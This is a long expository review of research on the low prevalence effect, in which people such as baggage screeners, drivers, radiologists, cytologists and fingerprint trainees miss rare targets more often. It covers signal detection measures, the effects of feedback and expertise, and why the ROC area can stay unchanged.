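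Baggage screening has some features of both kinds of task. The images are difficult, but Fleck and Mitroff cited inspection times of only three to five seconds per bag, so screeners may answer too hastily. They recommended letting screeners rewind the conveyor belt or look at an image again. They thought hasty answers were unlikely to cause misses in radiology, where readers spend much longer on each image.

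Habit can't explain the whole effect even in simple tasks. *Relative Prevalence* describes an experiment in which people gave one response to red or blue targets and another to green ones. Red and blue together made up half the trials, so neither response should have become more habitual than the other. Prevalence still affected how fast and how often people detected the red and blue targets.

### When people cannot stop early

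If people missed rare targets only because they gave up too soon, the effect should disappear when the experimenter decides how long they look. Michael Hout and colleagues tested this in *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015). Observers looked for teddy bears and butterflies, one common and the other rare. Half the trials contained a target, so observers did not get into the habit of answering "absent".

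Some observers searched ordinary displays while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Their attention reached common targets more efficiently than rare ones, and they recognised common targets faster once they looked at them. They often looked directly at a rare target and failed to report it. Other observers saw pictures one after another in a rapid stream and could answer only when it ended, so they could not stop early, but they still missed a larger share of rare targets than of common ones.

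These failures occur in the first two steps of a search, guidance and judgement. They also explain how searchers can miss a rare kind of target more often even when targets in general are common, as in the Airport Scanner game. A searcher who gives up early should miss both rare and common targets more often, unless something leads her to the common ones first.

Road hazards provide a more realistic test, because a driver usually has only a moment to notice them. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed 16 licensed drivers dashboard-camera clips, each lasting a third of a second. The drivers reported whether each clip contained a hazard that would require a response, such as a car braking suddenly or an animal on the road. They missed 18.2% of the hazards when half the clips contained one and 39.7% when only 4% did. Their false alarm rate fell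 from 8.6% to 1.4%.

Lack of practice at recognising hazards doesn't seem to explain why drivers missed more of them when they were rare. The rare-hazard session contained only 20 hazards, compared with 220 in the common-hazard session. But in the first 40 clips of the common-hazard session, which contained about 20 hazards, drivers missed only 18.9% of them, a much lower rate than in the rare-hazard session.

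This experiment measures the decision criterion more cleanly than an ordinary search, in which c partly reflects early stopping. Every driver saw each clip for the same time, yet c rose from 0.24 to 0.99, with no significant change in d′. The drivers became stricter, but again by less than the formula gives for someone minimising errors, who would have raised c by about 1.3 with a d′ of about 2.4. Some drivers may also have looked at the wrong part of the road, because they saw each clip for only a third of a second.

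In another version, Kosovicheva and colleagues asked a new group of 16 drivers after every clip whether they wanted to change their answer. The drivers missed 34.1% of the hazards at 4% prevalence and 18.0% at 50%. The gap was 16 percentage points, compared with 21 or 22 in the first experiment. It may have been smaller because drivers could correct slips, or because the participants were different.

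Another 32 drivers watched clips and missed 36.6% of the hazards at 10% prevalence and 56.9% at 1%. The 1% session had only five hazards, so each miss changed a driver's score by 20 percentage points, and the group average is more reliable than any one driver's score. Half of these drivers had read a warning that people often miss rare events, but it made no reliable difference. All of them learned after each clip whether they had answered correctly. This feedback matters a great deal, because in a version without it, drivers missed about as many hazards at 4% prevalence as at 50%.

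### Making people search for longer

In experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues slowed observers down with "speeding tickets", a penalty for answering too fast, but the observers still missed many rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists forced slowing among the manipulations in those experiments that failed to improve detection. Longer searches should have prevented some misses even if early stopping is only one cause of them.

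Fleck and Mitroff suggested three reasons why the penalty might have failed even if haste causes misses. Observers had to keep track of their own speed, which gave them a second task. They may have learned to wait before they started searching, so the extra seconds added nothing to the search. Or the delay may have been too short to overcome the habit of answering "absent". All three are plausible, so a longer response time is a poor measure of how thoroughly someone has searched.

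Kunar and colleagues instead tried to spread the search out by dividing the display of Ts and Ls in two and showing one part before the other. In one experiment the parts were the left and right halves of the screen. In another, the two sets of letters were mixed together across the screen. Neither arrangement reduced errors at 2% prevalence, although both gave people fewer new letters to deal with at a time.

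A more direct approach is to show people where they have not looked. Eye-tracking studies had found that people often answer "absent" without looking at the target. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* used an eye tracker to mark the parts of the image that an observer had or had not inspected, but this did not improve performance. Observers who can see which areas remain may still decide not to search them, or may look at them too briefly to recognise anything.

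*Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* reports that observers were more accurate when each image was cut into pieces and the pieces were shown in a rapid stream, so that observers no longer chose where to look or when to move on. This may have worked where the divided displays failed because Kunar and colleagues' observers still had to search each half themselves. But better accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a smaller low prevalence effect, since seeing the whole image could help just as much with common targets. The rapid streams of teddy bears and butterflies also show that people can miss rare targets in pictures presented one by one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes another approach, which is to add cases with a known target.

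More time may also help little if the searcher is thinking about something else. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) argue in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* that this is the main reason people miss rare targets. They measured how often the minds of 60 people from the general population wandered while they searched for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence.

Mind wandering is compatible with the other explanations, because it could cause a failure at any step. Someone who is planning dinner may leave part of the bag unsearched, look at a gun without recognising it or press the usual key. But a general tendency to daydream would raise the miss rate at both high and low prevalence, so mind wandering can explain the low prevalence effect only if it happens more often or causes more misses when targets are rare. It also doesn't easily explain why false alarms fall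 so sharply, or why people searching for two kinds of target in the same session miss more of the rarer kind. I doubt that it is the main cause in every task, but it could explain why slowing people down has helped so little.

### Rare targets that come readily to mind

Some rare targets are much easier to find than others, even when people have seen them equally rarely. In *The influence of category representativeness on the low prevalence effect*, O'Donnell and Wyble (2022) suspected that the knowledge searchers bring from outside the task makes them less likely to miss the targets they think of first. For example, a traveller told to look for "prohibited items" will probably think of a gun before a can of petrol.

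First, 44 students had 45 seconds to list things that passengers are not allowed to pack in carry-on bags. Of these students, 23 named knives and nobody named gas cans. Another 50 students then searched for prohibited items in displays of four pictures, with up to two seconds to answer for each display. Half of the 400 displays contained a target. For one group, 180 of the targets were knives and 20 were gas cans, and for the other group the numbers were reversed.

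| Target | Found when common | Found when rare | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knives | 94.7% | 83.8% | 10.9 |
| Gas cans | 87.8% | 44.8% | 43.0 |

Rarity lowered the searchers' detection rate by about four times as many percentage points for gas cans as for knives. When both were common, the rate was already lower for gas cans, but by only seven points.

To explain this, O'Donnell and Wyble propose that each kind of target has a level of activation, meaning how strongly the searcher's attention favours it. The instruction to look for prohibited items activates knives more than gas cans from the start. Finding a gas can then raises the activation of gas cans and slightly lowers that of the kinds that did not appear. But finding any prohibited item also reminds the searcher of the whole category, which raises the activation of its best-known members, such as knives, the most.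 Knives therefore keep some of their advantage even if the searcher mostly finds gas cans, while rare gas cans gain little activation when the searcher finds knives.

Students may have been unfamiliar with gas cans, or knives may have attracted attention because they are threatening. O'Donnell and Wyble therefore repeated the experiment with two objects that students had rated as similar in emotional tone. They found the same pattern with water bottles, which twelve students had named in the listing task, and fireworks, which two had named.

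These results fit a loss of guidance but do not prove it. Many people probably had time to look at all four pictures in two seconds. They may have looked at a rare gas can and failed to connect it with the category, which would be a failure of judgement. Answers and response times cannot distinguish between these explanations without a record of where people looked.

Whichever step is responsible, how often people miss a target depends on more than its prevalence. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that when people searched for several targets at once, detection improved gradually with prevalence. But the knives and gas cans show that two targets with the same prevalence can have very different miss rates. People are most likely to miss rare targets that they would not have thought of as examples of what they are looking for.

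| Mechanism | Observable sign | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker guidance towards rare targets | Attention takes longer to reach them | Eye tracking in *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect*; consistent results in O’Donnell and Wyble |
| Stricter judgement of each object | People look at a target without reporting it; false alarms fall sharply | *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect*; Wolfe and Van Wert; Kosovicheva and colleagues |
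| Lower quitting threshold | People inspect fewer objects and answer "absent" sooner | Wolfe and Van Wert; eye tracking reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* |
| Hasty or habitual response | People correct their own misses without feedback | Strong in the easy search of Fleck and Mitroff; weaker in harder searches |
| Guessing from expectation | Answers follow expected prevalence even when no targets appear | *Prevalence-based decisions undermine visual search* |
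| Mind wandering, which may act at any step | Misses coincide with lapses of attention | Dewis and colleagues |

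## How feedback can strengthen, remove or reverse the effect

Drivers who watched dashboard-camera clips missed a larger share of the hazards when hazards were rare, but only if they received feedback after every clip. Feedback probably works by changing what people expect to see or how they judge their own answers, since it doesn't change what is in a clip.

Suppose Ada, whose d′ is 2, moves from a pile in which 50% of the bags hold a weapon to one in which 10% do, and nobody tells her the rate has changed. At first she keeps her neutral criterion, so her miss and false alarm rates stay at 16%. She used to make 8 misses and 8 false alarms per 100 bags, and now she makes about 2 misses and 14 false alarms. If a supervisor tells her after each bag whether she was right, she learns that nine out of ten of her mistakes are false alarms and that her "no weapon" answers are correct 98% of the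 time. She can avoid most of her mistakes by reporting fewer weapons.

Without feedback, Ada knows only what she answered. She used to report a weapon in 50 bags out of 100, and now she does so in about 23. Weapons may have become rarer, or she may have started to overlook them. If she suspects she is overlooking them, she will begin to report bags she would previously have let through. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) propose in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* that these two inferences shift people's criteria in opposite directions. The table shows where each would take Ada at 10% prevalence if she followed it fully.

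| What Ada tries to do | c | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep her old criterion | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| With feedback: make as many misses as false alarms | 0.72 | 39% | 4% |
| Without feedback: report a weapon in half the bags again | −0.87 | 3% | 45% |

### When a category widens

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that as targets become rarer, people can become more lenient about what counts as one, including borderline cases they would have left out before. They call this widening of the category prevalence-induced concept change.

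In the first experiment, 21 Harvard students judged 1,000 colored dots in 100 shades from very purple to very blue. Each dot stayed on a grey screen for half a second. The students pressed a key for "blue" or "not blue" and were not told whether they were right. The experimenters counted the bluer half of the range as blue. For about half of the students, 50% of the dots were blue throughout. For the others, the share was 50% in the first 200 dots, then 40%, 28% and 16% in the next three sets of 50, and 6% in the last 650. All the students knew from the start that some sets might have many blue dots and others only a few.

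The experimenters compared each group's answers to the first 200 dots with its answers to the last 200. Students who saw a constant share of blue dots judged the colors the same way both times, but those who saw fewer and fewer blue dots became more likely to call a dot of a given color blue. In the follow-up experiments, this change appeared in the middle of the range, where the colors were ambiguous. The change resembles a fall in the criterion, although Levari and colleagues did not calculate d′ or c because there is no objectively right answer to whether a purplish dot is blue.

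The widening still occurred when the experimenters told people that blue dots would become less common, when they asked people to judge each color consistently, and when the share of blue dots dropped suddenly instead of gradually. A $10 bonus for the five most consistent participants reduced the effect but did not remove it. When blue dots became more common, people called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue.

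People also widened their categories when they read text at their own pace. In the last experiment, 84 students acted as members of a research ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals. For half of the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. By the end, these students were more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, such as one to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a natural remedy for itching.

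Whether such a change is a mistake depends on the category. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper can sensibly relax her standard for a ripe banana when yellow ones run out, but a radiologist should not relax her standard for a tumor just because she has seen few lately.

### Switching feedback on and off

Unlike most studies of the low prevalence effect, the dot experiment gave no feedback, had people judge one object at a time, and used a category with no clear boundary. To find out whether feedback mattered, Lyu and colleagues used the same task with and without it.

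The analysis of the first experiment covered 51 people who judged dots from a similar range of colors online, in one set of 600 with feedback and one set of 600 without. In each set, half of the first 200 dots were blue, and 10% of the remaining 400 were. About half of the people had feedback in the first set and the rest had it in the second. With feedback, people called fewer dots blue when blue dots became rare, which is the low prevalence effect. Without feedback, the same people called more dots blue when this happened. Their d′ stayed largely the same in both cases.

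A second experiment tested 48 people on shapes ranging from bumpy to rounded. With feedback, people again became stricter when the rounded shapes were rare. Without feedback, they widened the category only if they had not yet done the version with feedback. Those who had done that version first stayed about as strict as they had been at the end of it, even without feedback.

When targets were rare and people received feedback, they sometimes rejected even the bluest dots and the roundest shapes. A small rise in the criterion should affect ambiguous items much more than these clear ones. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people were also answering too hastily, since they responded 31 milliseconds faster at low prevalence in the color task and 57 milliseconds faster in the shape task.

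The experiments also don't show which part of the feedback mattered. It taught people how rare the targets were and where the experimenters had drawn the line between "blue" and "not blue". Without feedback, people could draw that line wherever they liked. Knowing the prevalence can be enough. The students in the blood-cell experiments by Trueblood's group knew it in advance and became stricter without feedback. Yet Levari's students widened their category of "blue" even after hearing that blue dots would become less common. They may have needed to know how rare the dots would be, or they may have been freer to change their minds because "blue" had no agreed boundary.

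### Skin lesions and blood cells

The test with the most participants comes from DiagnosUs, a phone app on which people compete to label medical images. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, asked 803 people to judge whether photographs showed a melanoma, a type of skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each block of 80 images contained either 40 or 16 melanomas, and in each block people got feedback either after every image or not at all. The app did not tell them which kind of block they were doing.

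Wolfe analysed 2,080 blocks, after removing those in which people did little better than guessing. With feedback, people used a stricter criterion at 20% prevalence than at 50%. Without feedback, their average criterion went from 0.34 at 50% prevalence to 0.31 at 20%, a small change towards leniency that could easily be chance (p = .47). With roughly 500 blocks in each condition, the analysis would probably have detected a large reversal.

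A block with few melanomas and feedback also made people stricter in the next block, whatever kind of block that was, while one with many melanomas and feedback made them more lenient. Blocks without feedback had no clear influence on the next one. The lasting effects of feedback did not fade measurably, even when more than two hours or several days passed between blocks. Wolfe compares them to education, because people seem to have learned how to respond and remembered it.

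Only one participant was a dermatologist, so the study provides little evidence about specialists. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) tested 21 professionals with relevant experience, mostly medical technologists, and 25 novices. Participants looked at white blood cells one at a time, for two seconds each, and decided whether each was a cancerous blast. Three specialists had classified the 748 images beforehand. Everyone judged 360 cells with feedback and 360 without. In each set, half of the first 120 cells were blasts and 20% of the other 240 were. The experimenters did not tell participants how common blasts would be.

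The criteria in the table are calculated from a regression that Lyu and colleagues published. The miss rates are approximate because they are calculated from these criteria and the corresponding d′ values as if each group were one average person.

| Observers | Feedback | c at 50% | c at 20% | Miss rate at 50% | Miss rate at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Yes | −0.04 | 0.55 | 36% | 60% |
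| Novices | No | 0.45 | 0.39 | 52% | 51% |
| Professionals | Yes | 0.01 | 0.27 | 23% | 30% |
| Professionals | No | 0.48 | 0.43 | 40% | 35% |

With feedback, both groups adopted a stricter criterion when blasts were rare, though the professionals' criterion rose less than half as much as the novices'. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed reliably.

People who show no low prevalence effect can still miss many targets. On these estimates, the professionals missed more blasts without feedback than with it at both prevalences, because they were reluctant to report blasts from the start. Part of the reason is the order of the sets. Novices who had just finished the set with feedback began the set without it at a criterion of 0.89, compared with 0.04 for novices who had not yet had feedback.

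Order cannot fully explain the professionals' results. Those who began without feedback had a criterion of 0.37 while half the cells were still blasts, so they were already reluctant to call a cell a blast. Lyu and colleagues suggest that they may have brought this reluctance from work, where blasts may be uncommon, although nobody measured how common they were there. If so, the professionals already had a low prevalence effect when they arrived, and making blasts rarer during the experiment could not reveal it. This interpretation is plausible but not established, because only nine professionals did the sets in this order.

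### Roads, faces and letters

Other applied tasks mostly show the same asymmetry, in which feedback makes people stricter at low prevalence but its absence does not reliably make them more lenient. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024) reused the drivers' answers to the dashboard-camera clips. According to Caruso and colleagues, drivers without feedback were comparatively lenient, but not enough to count as concept change. Because the data are the same, this finding does not independently confirm the earlier result.

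Studies of identity document checks have given less consistent results. In 2018, Papesh and colleagues asked people whether two photographs showed the same person and found the low prevalence effect for mismatched faces only when people received feedback. According to Lyu and colleagues' description of the results, rarity without feedback slightly lowered the miss rate and raised the false alarm rate. Lyu and colleagues also cite one face-matching study in which people without feedback became more lenient and another in which their criterion did not change significantly.

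*You shall not pass* (Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues, 2020) varied feedback in two of its three experiments. People compared a face with an identity card when 20%, 50% or 80% of the cards belonged to someone else, and received feedback after every answer, only after mistakes or not at all. Feedback made the low prevalence effect worse by affecting discriminability (d′) as well as the criterion, whereas it had little effect on d′ in the color and blood-cell tasks. Feedback therefore does not necessarily make people better at recognising a mismatch.

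Cox tested the effect of feedback on visual search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 80% or 20% of displays. The 106 people who received feedback missed more targets and gave up sooner when targets were rare. The 98 who received none showed no reliable change in misses or in how soon they gave up, but they raised more false alarms when targets were rare. Cox interprets the extra false alarms as concept change. But if people had only become more willing to report a T, they should also have missed fewer targets. Because misses stayed about the same, the extra false alarms could instead mean that people became worse at telling displays with a T from displays without one.

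### How much feedback adds

In the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, the criterion shifted more when participants received trial-by-trial feedback than when they did not. The difference was b = −0.97 in units of Hedges' g, based on 56 comparisons from 28 publications. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.86 to −0.08, so the true difference could be very large or close to zero. The studies with feedback may also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to feedback.

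The average shift across all the studies was −1.80. If feedback made the shift about 0.97 larger in the studies that used it, the average without feedback would be roughly between −0.8 and −1.8. This suggests that feedback strengthens the low prevalence effect in visual search but isn't necessary for it.

Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference for block feedback, in which people receive a summary of their performance after a set of cases (b = 0.14, interval −0.27 to 0.55). They suggest that feedback may have to be immediate to make people stricter. They also suggest that people may learn the bias implicitly, because delayed feedback is known to disrupt implicit learning.

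The evidence for this is thin. All six estimates for block feedback came from a single publication, so one unusual task could explain the result. Caruso and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by Kunar's group in which people searching mammograms became more lenient when block summaries exaggerated their misses. So a summary can change the criterion, at least if its message is strong enough. A purely implicit bias also wouldn't easily explain why students became stricter after simply learning the prevalence.

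### Jobs in which feedback is scarce

A radiologist may not learn for months, or ever, whether she missed a tumor. Lyu and colleagues note that anyone who could give perfect feedback on each case would not need someone else to do the task. Laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore overstate how much rarity raises the miss rate in such jobs, as Caruso and colleagues conclude from their own results.

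There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on that conclusion. Fleck and Mitroff's observers showed a clear low prevalence effect without any feedback. They knew what a tool looked like, so they could notice for themselves how rarely one appeared. Ada would also have less reason to doubt her eyesight if the weapons in her bags were always obvious. Concept change appears most reliably when people don't know the prevalence and have no clear standard for what counts as a target.

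Most professional screeners already know that their targets are rare. Lyu and colleagues cite experiments in which experts showed the low prevalence effect without feedback. They think the experts' knowledge of the usual prevalence probably influenced the results. Earlier feedback may matter too, if the after-effects in Wolfe's skin-lesion study also occur when people move from training to work.

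The feedback screeners receive may mislead them. Wolfe points out that airport officers who open a suspicious bag learn at once whether it holds a weapon, but they probably don't hear about weapons they missed. If Ada worked there, every mistake she heard about would be a false alarm, which would give her even more reason to become strict than complete feedback would. This is an inference from how feedback seems to work. Lyu and colleagues list delayed and incomplete feedback among the conditions researchers have yet to test.

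## Whether expertise and training protect screeners

Most people in the experiments on rare targets were students or members of the public. A professional screener differs from them in three ways, all of which people tend to call expertise. She is better at telling targets from harmless cases (higher discriminability, or d′). She knows from her work how rare the targets are. She has practised searching for years, so she knows where to look and when to move on. Each of these advantages should affect her misses differently.

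Better discrimination should reduce misses at every prevalence. It should also make rarity matter less, because a searcher with clear evidence has less reason to rely on how common targets are. The table shows four invented searchers who each use the criterion that minimises their errors, counting a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

| d′ | Misses at 50% prevalence | Misses at 10% | Misses at 1% | Rise in c from 50% to 1% |
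|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 96% | over 99% | 4.60 |
| 2 | 16% | 54% | 90% | 2.30 |
| 3 | 7% | 22% | 51% | 1.53 |
| 4 | 2% | 7% | 20% | 1.15 |

When prevalence falls from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rises by 74 percentage points for the searcher with a d′ of 2 and by 17 points for the one with a d′ of 4. The better searcher's miss rate is still almost nine times as high at 1% prevalence as at 50%. On this account, good discrimination reduces the low prevalence effect but does not eliminate it.

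Knowing how rare targets are should make a screener miss more of them. A student has to learn during the experiment that only one bag in a hundred holds a weapon, whereas a radiologist already knows that almost every mammogram is normal, so she can set a strict criterion from the first case. Professionals also know how much harm a miss can do, which should make them more lenient, so their experience could move the criterion in either direction.

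The effect of practice is harder to predict. Practice should help a screener get to the target before she stops searching, and recognise it when she sees it. But most of her practice consists of looking at harmless cases and moving on, which could teach her to move on sooner.

A common summary of the research is that experts are better at telling targets from non-targets, but still become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare. To test this claim, researchers have to measure both discrimination and the criterion in people who do the job.

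### Cancers slipped into a working clinic

The most realistic test took place in a large hospital's breast-screening service. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) compared how radiologists read the same 100 mammograms during normal work and in an experiment.

Birdwell, a radiologist, chose 100 cases, 50 of which showed cancer. Some of these 50 were mammograms on which screening had found a tumour that a biopsy later confirmed. Others were taken a year or two before such a finding, and a radiologist had read them as normal, although the tumour was visible in hindsight. The other 50 cases came from women who showed no sign of cancer for at least two years afterwards. Birdwell included a range of tumour types and levels of difficulty, and 46% of the cases came with an earlier mammogram for comparison.

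Over nine months, the researchers inserted these cases into the ordinary screening work under invented names. The 14 radiologists had between 5 and 30 years of experience. They had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. They learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file a final abnormal report on it. The insertions raised the prevalence of cancer among the cases they read from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each inserted case went to one radiologist, and each radiologist saw only seven or eight, so Evans and colleagues treated the whole practice as a single reader.

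Nine months after the clinical part ended, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases, half of which had cancer, in a laboratory session of about three hours. The main analysis left out any case that a radiologist had already read in the clinic. The d′ and c values in the table were calculated from the published rates.

| Setting | Prevalence | Cancers missed | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
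| Clinic | about 1% | 30% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |

The difference in misses was statistically significant (p < .005), but the difference in false alarms was not. In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. All six laboratory readers found seven of those 15, so the practice missed some cancers that every one of these readers could find. At least one reader found each of the other eight, but this is weaker evidence because six readers have six chances to notice each cancer.

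The pattern was the same, though with less statistical power, when Evans and colleagues looked only at the clinical readings made by the six laboratory readers, which were 41% of the total. This suggests that the pattern didn't arise just because those six were the best of the 14.

Part of the difference looks like the familiar shift in the criterion, which was 0.44 higher in the clinic. That shift is small compared with the optimal one: a reader with a d′ of about 1.6 who wanted to minimise her errors would raise her criterion by 2.9 between 50% and 1% prevalence.

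A stricter criterion explains only some of the extra misses. If d′ had stayed at 1.79 while false alarms fell from 27% to 20%, the miss rate would have risen from 12% to about 17%, but it rose to 30%. The radiologists therefore also seem to have been worse at telling cancers from normal cases in the clinic. With only 50 cancers and 50 normal cases read once each, that drop in d′ could easily be chance. If it is real, they may have ended some searches too early, or something else about the clinic may have interfered.

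The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. A false alarm in the clinic sends a woman for further tests, but in the laboratory it has no consequences. This difference would justify a stricter criterion in the clinic even if cancer were equally common in both places. The radiologists also knew that the researchers were testing them in the laboratory, and may have examined each image more closely than they would on a working day.

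Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. This is a good reply to the suggestion that radiologists try less hard at work, but it doesn't address the consequences of false alarms. They also explain why nobody can run the ideal version of the study. If half of the cases in a screening clinic had cancer, or even a tenth, the radiologists would notice at once, and a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would take too long. They suggest comparing cases slipped into screening with cases slipped into the follow-up clinic, where cancer is much more common and radiologists would also believe the patients were real.

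Wolfe later estimated from these results that perhaps half of the errors in breast screening might come from low prevalence. The estimate could be as high as 60%, since the error rate was 30% in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Both estimates assume that prevalence caused the whole difference between the two settings, so they are better treated as upper limits. The test set may also have contained more of the cancers that people miss in the clinic than an ordinary sample would, because some came from mammograms that a radiologist had already passed as normal there.

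### Cytologists, airport officers and forensic students

Wolfe also cites an earlier study in which he and Evans changed only the prevalence of abnormalities for cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer. Groups in Boston and South Wales looked at photographs of cells taken through a microscope, with abnormalities in 50% of the images in one condition and in 2% or 5% in the other. The Boston group rated each image on a four-point scale from normal to abnormal, and the Welsh group also marked where the abnormality was.

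In Boston, the cytologists missed 17% of the abnormalities at the higher prevalence and 30% at the lower one. The Welsh group also missed more at the lower prevalence. No patient's treatment depended on the answers in either condition, so the consequences of a false alarm cannot explain the higher miss rate at low prevalence. The cytology study is therefore better evidence than the mammography study that rarity itself affects experts, but worse evidence of how often they miss abnormalities at work.

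Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested baggage screeners who had just finished their training. According to Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners searched five sets of bags, with banned objects common in the fourth set and rare in the others. They found a larger share of the objects when there were more to find, and some of the improvement lasted into the final set. Because the fourth set came late, practice may have contributed to both results. The experiment shows that training does not remove the effect, but it did not test screeners with years of experience.

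Forensic examiners decide whether a fingerprint from a crime scene matches a suspect's. They probably see far more matching pairs than non-matching ones, so the rare thing they need to notice is a difference. If they overlook it, they may help to convict an innocent person.

For *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees*, Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022) tested 224 people online, about half of them forensic science students and the rest untrained. Everyone judged whether 100 pairs of prints matched and was told after each pair whether they were right. Half of the pairs matched for some participants, while 90 of the 100 matched for others, making non-matches rare.

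People wrongly called 45% of the non-matching pairs a match when non-matches were common, and 70% when they were rare. Growns and colleagues call this error a false alarm because they treat a match as the target. But it corresponds to missing a weapon or a tumour, since the non-match is the rare case the examiner must not overlook. People made the opposite error less often when non-matches were rare, rejecting 13% of the true matches, compared with 29% when half of the pairs matched.

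The students were somewhat better than the novices at telling matches from non-matches, but rarity raised the error rate by almost the same amount in both groups. This comparison is imprecise, though, and its confidence interval includes effects in the students from about half to about one and a half times as large as in the novices.

Neither group relied too heavily on how common matches were, if the aim was to be right as often as possible. When 90 of 100 pairs matched, people made about 19 errors on average. Someone who answered "match" every time would have made only ten, but would also have accused every innocent suspect in the set. The total number of errors is therefore a poor guide to what an examiner should do.

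The students in this study had spent an average of 20 months on their courses, and only half had received any instruction in fingerprints, typically for a few months. When Growns and colleagues compared only those who had received this instruction with the novices, the results did not change. They also asked some participants to rate how similar five regions of the two prints looked before deciding, a method that had improved accuracy in comparing faces. It made no reliable difference to the low prevalence effect. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about students on forensic courses than about examiners with long careers.

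### Rare cancers that radiologists did not miss

One experiment found the reverse of the usual pattern in experts. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013) tested ten radiologists, who had 2 to 16 years of experience reading chest scans, and ten novices in their early twenties. Each person viewed 2,000 lung images over four sessions, with each image shown for at most one second. Half of the images contained a lesion, and people pressed one of four keys, one for each of three kinds of lesion and one for "none".

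| Lesion | Share of images | Missed by novices | Missed by radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulla, an air pocket that is usually harmless | 40% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| Ground-glass nodule, which can be an early cancer | 8% | 8.7% | 1.7% |
| Cancer | 2% | 11.5% | 1.5% |

The novices' miss rate appeared to rise as lesions became rarer, but the differences were not statistically reliable. The radiologists missed the common bullae significantly more often than either of the rarer lesions. Together, they were shown 400 cancers and missed about six.

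Nakashima and colleagues think that knowing how serious each lesion is protected the radiologists. Radiologists always follow up a cancer, but a single bulla matters so little medically that they often do not mention one they see. The novices' results make this explanation more plausible. If the cancers had simply been easier to see, the novices should have found them more easily too, but they did not.

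This explanation fits the formula for the best criterion, which falls as a miss becomes more serious. But telling people to be careful is not enough. Nakashima and colleagues point out that Rich's group had told novices how important the rare targets were, and the novices still missed many of them. Radiologists may have learned over years of practice to treat the signs of cancer differently. They may also be better at recognising a cancer than a bulla because they have studied cancers more closely.

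The experiment does not show that radiologists escape the low prevalence effect, because it never compared the same lesion at two prevalences. The radiologists might have missed an even smaller share of the cancers if 40% of the images had contained one. Their results for bullae are also ambiguous, because a radiologist who ignores bullae at work may have pressed "none" after seeing one.

The task was also easy by clinical standards. Bullae appeared as black circles, nodules as grey ones and cancers as white ones, all clearly larger than the blood vessels around them. The radiologists' d′ was about 4.5 to 4.7, compared with 1.4 to 1.8 in the mammography study, so there was little room for misses of any kind. Because half of the images contained a lesion, and each type of lesion had its own key, nobody could get into the habit of answering "none". Nakashima and colleagues suggest that this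 is why even the novices showed no clear effect. By contrast, in Wolfe's experiment that mixed common and rare tools, people only had to say whether a tool was present, and they missed more of the rare ones.

### Why the ROC area can stay the same

Some researchers have concluded that prevalence hardly affects radiologists. Their best-known evidence is a 2003 laboratory study by David Gur and his colleagues. According to Evans and colleagues, prevalence did not change the area under the radiologists' ROC curve in that study. Whether this contradicts the other findings depends on what that area measures.

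ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a name that comes from radar. To draw the curve, a researcher asks the reader how confident she is that each case contains a target. He then picks a cut-off, counts every rating above it as a report of a target, and calculates the hit and false alarm rates. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates. He repeats this for every possible cut-off and plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate.

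The area under the resulting curve is 1 for a perfect reader and 0.5 for one who guesses. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen case with a target gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen case without one. If the evidence is equally spread out in both kinds of case, it follows directly from d′:

area = Φ(d′ / √2)

Φ reverses the function z, so it turns a position on the normal curve back into a share. Ada and Ben both have a d′ of 2, so they have the same area, 0.92. Ben misses about three times as many weapons because their results are at different points on the same ROC curve. Cleo, with a d′ of 1, has an area of 0.76.

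The area depends only on how a reader ranks the cases, so it does not change if she becomes less suspicious of every case by the same amount. Suppose a radiologist rates three cancers 80, 60 and 40 and three healthy cases 50, 30 and 25, and reports anything above 35. She finds all three cancers and raises one false alarm. If cancers become rare and she lowers every rating by 20 points but keeps the same cutoff, she misses one cancer and raises no false alarms. The area is 0.89 both times, because the cancer has the higher rating in eight of the nine possible pairs of a cancer and a healthy case.

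Gur's result is therefore what a pure shift in the criterion would produce. Evans and colleagues report that when Gur and his colleagues reanalysed the data in 2008, the radiologists' confidence ratings did change with prevalence, in a way that would fit such a shift. A hospital that judged its readers by the ROC area alone would not notice if this shift made them miss more cancers.

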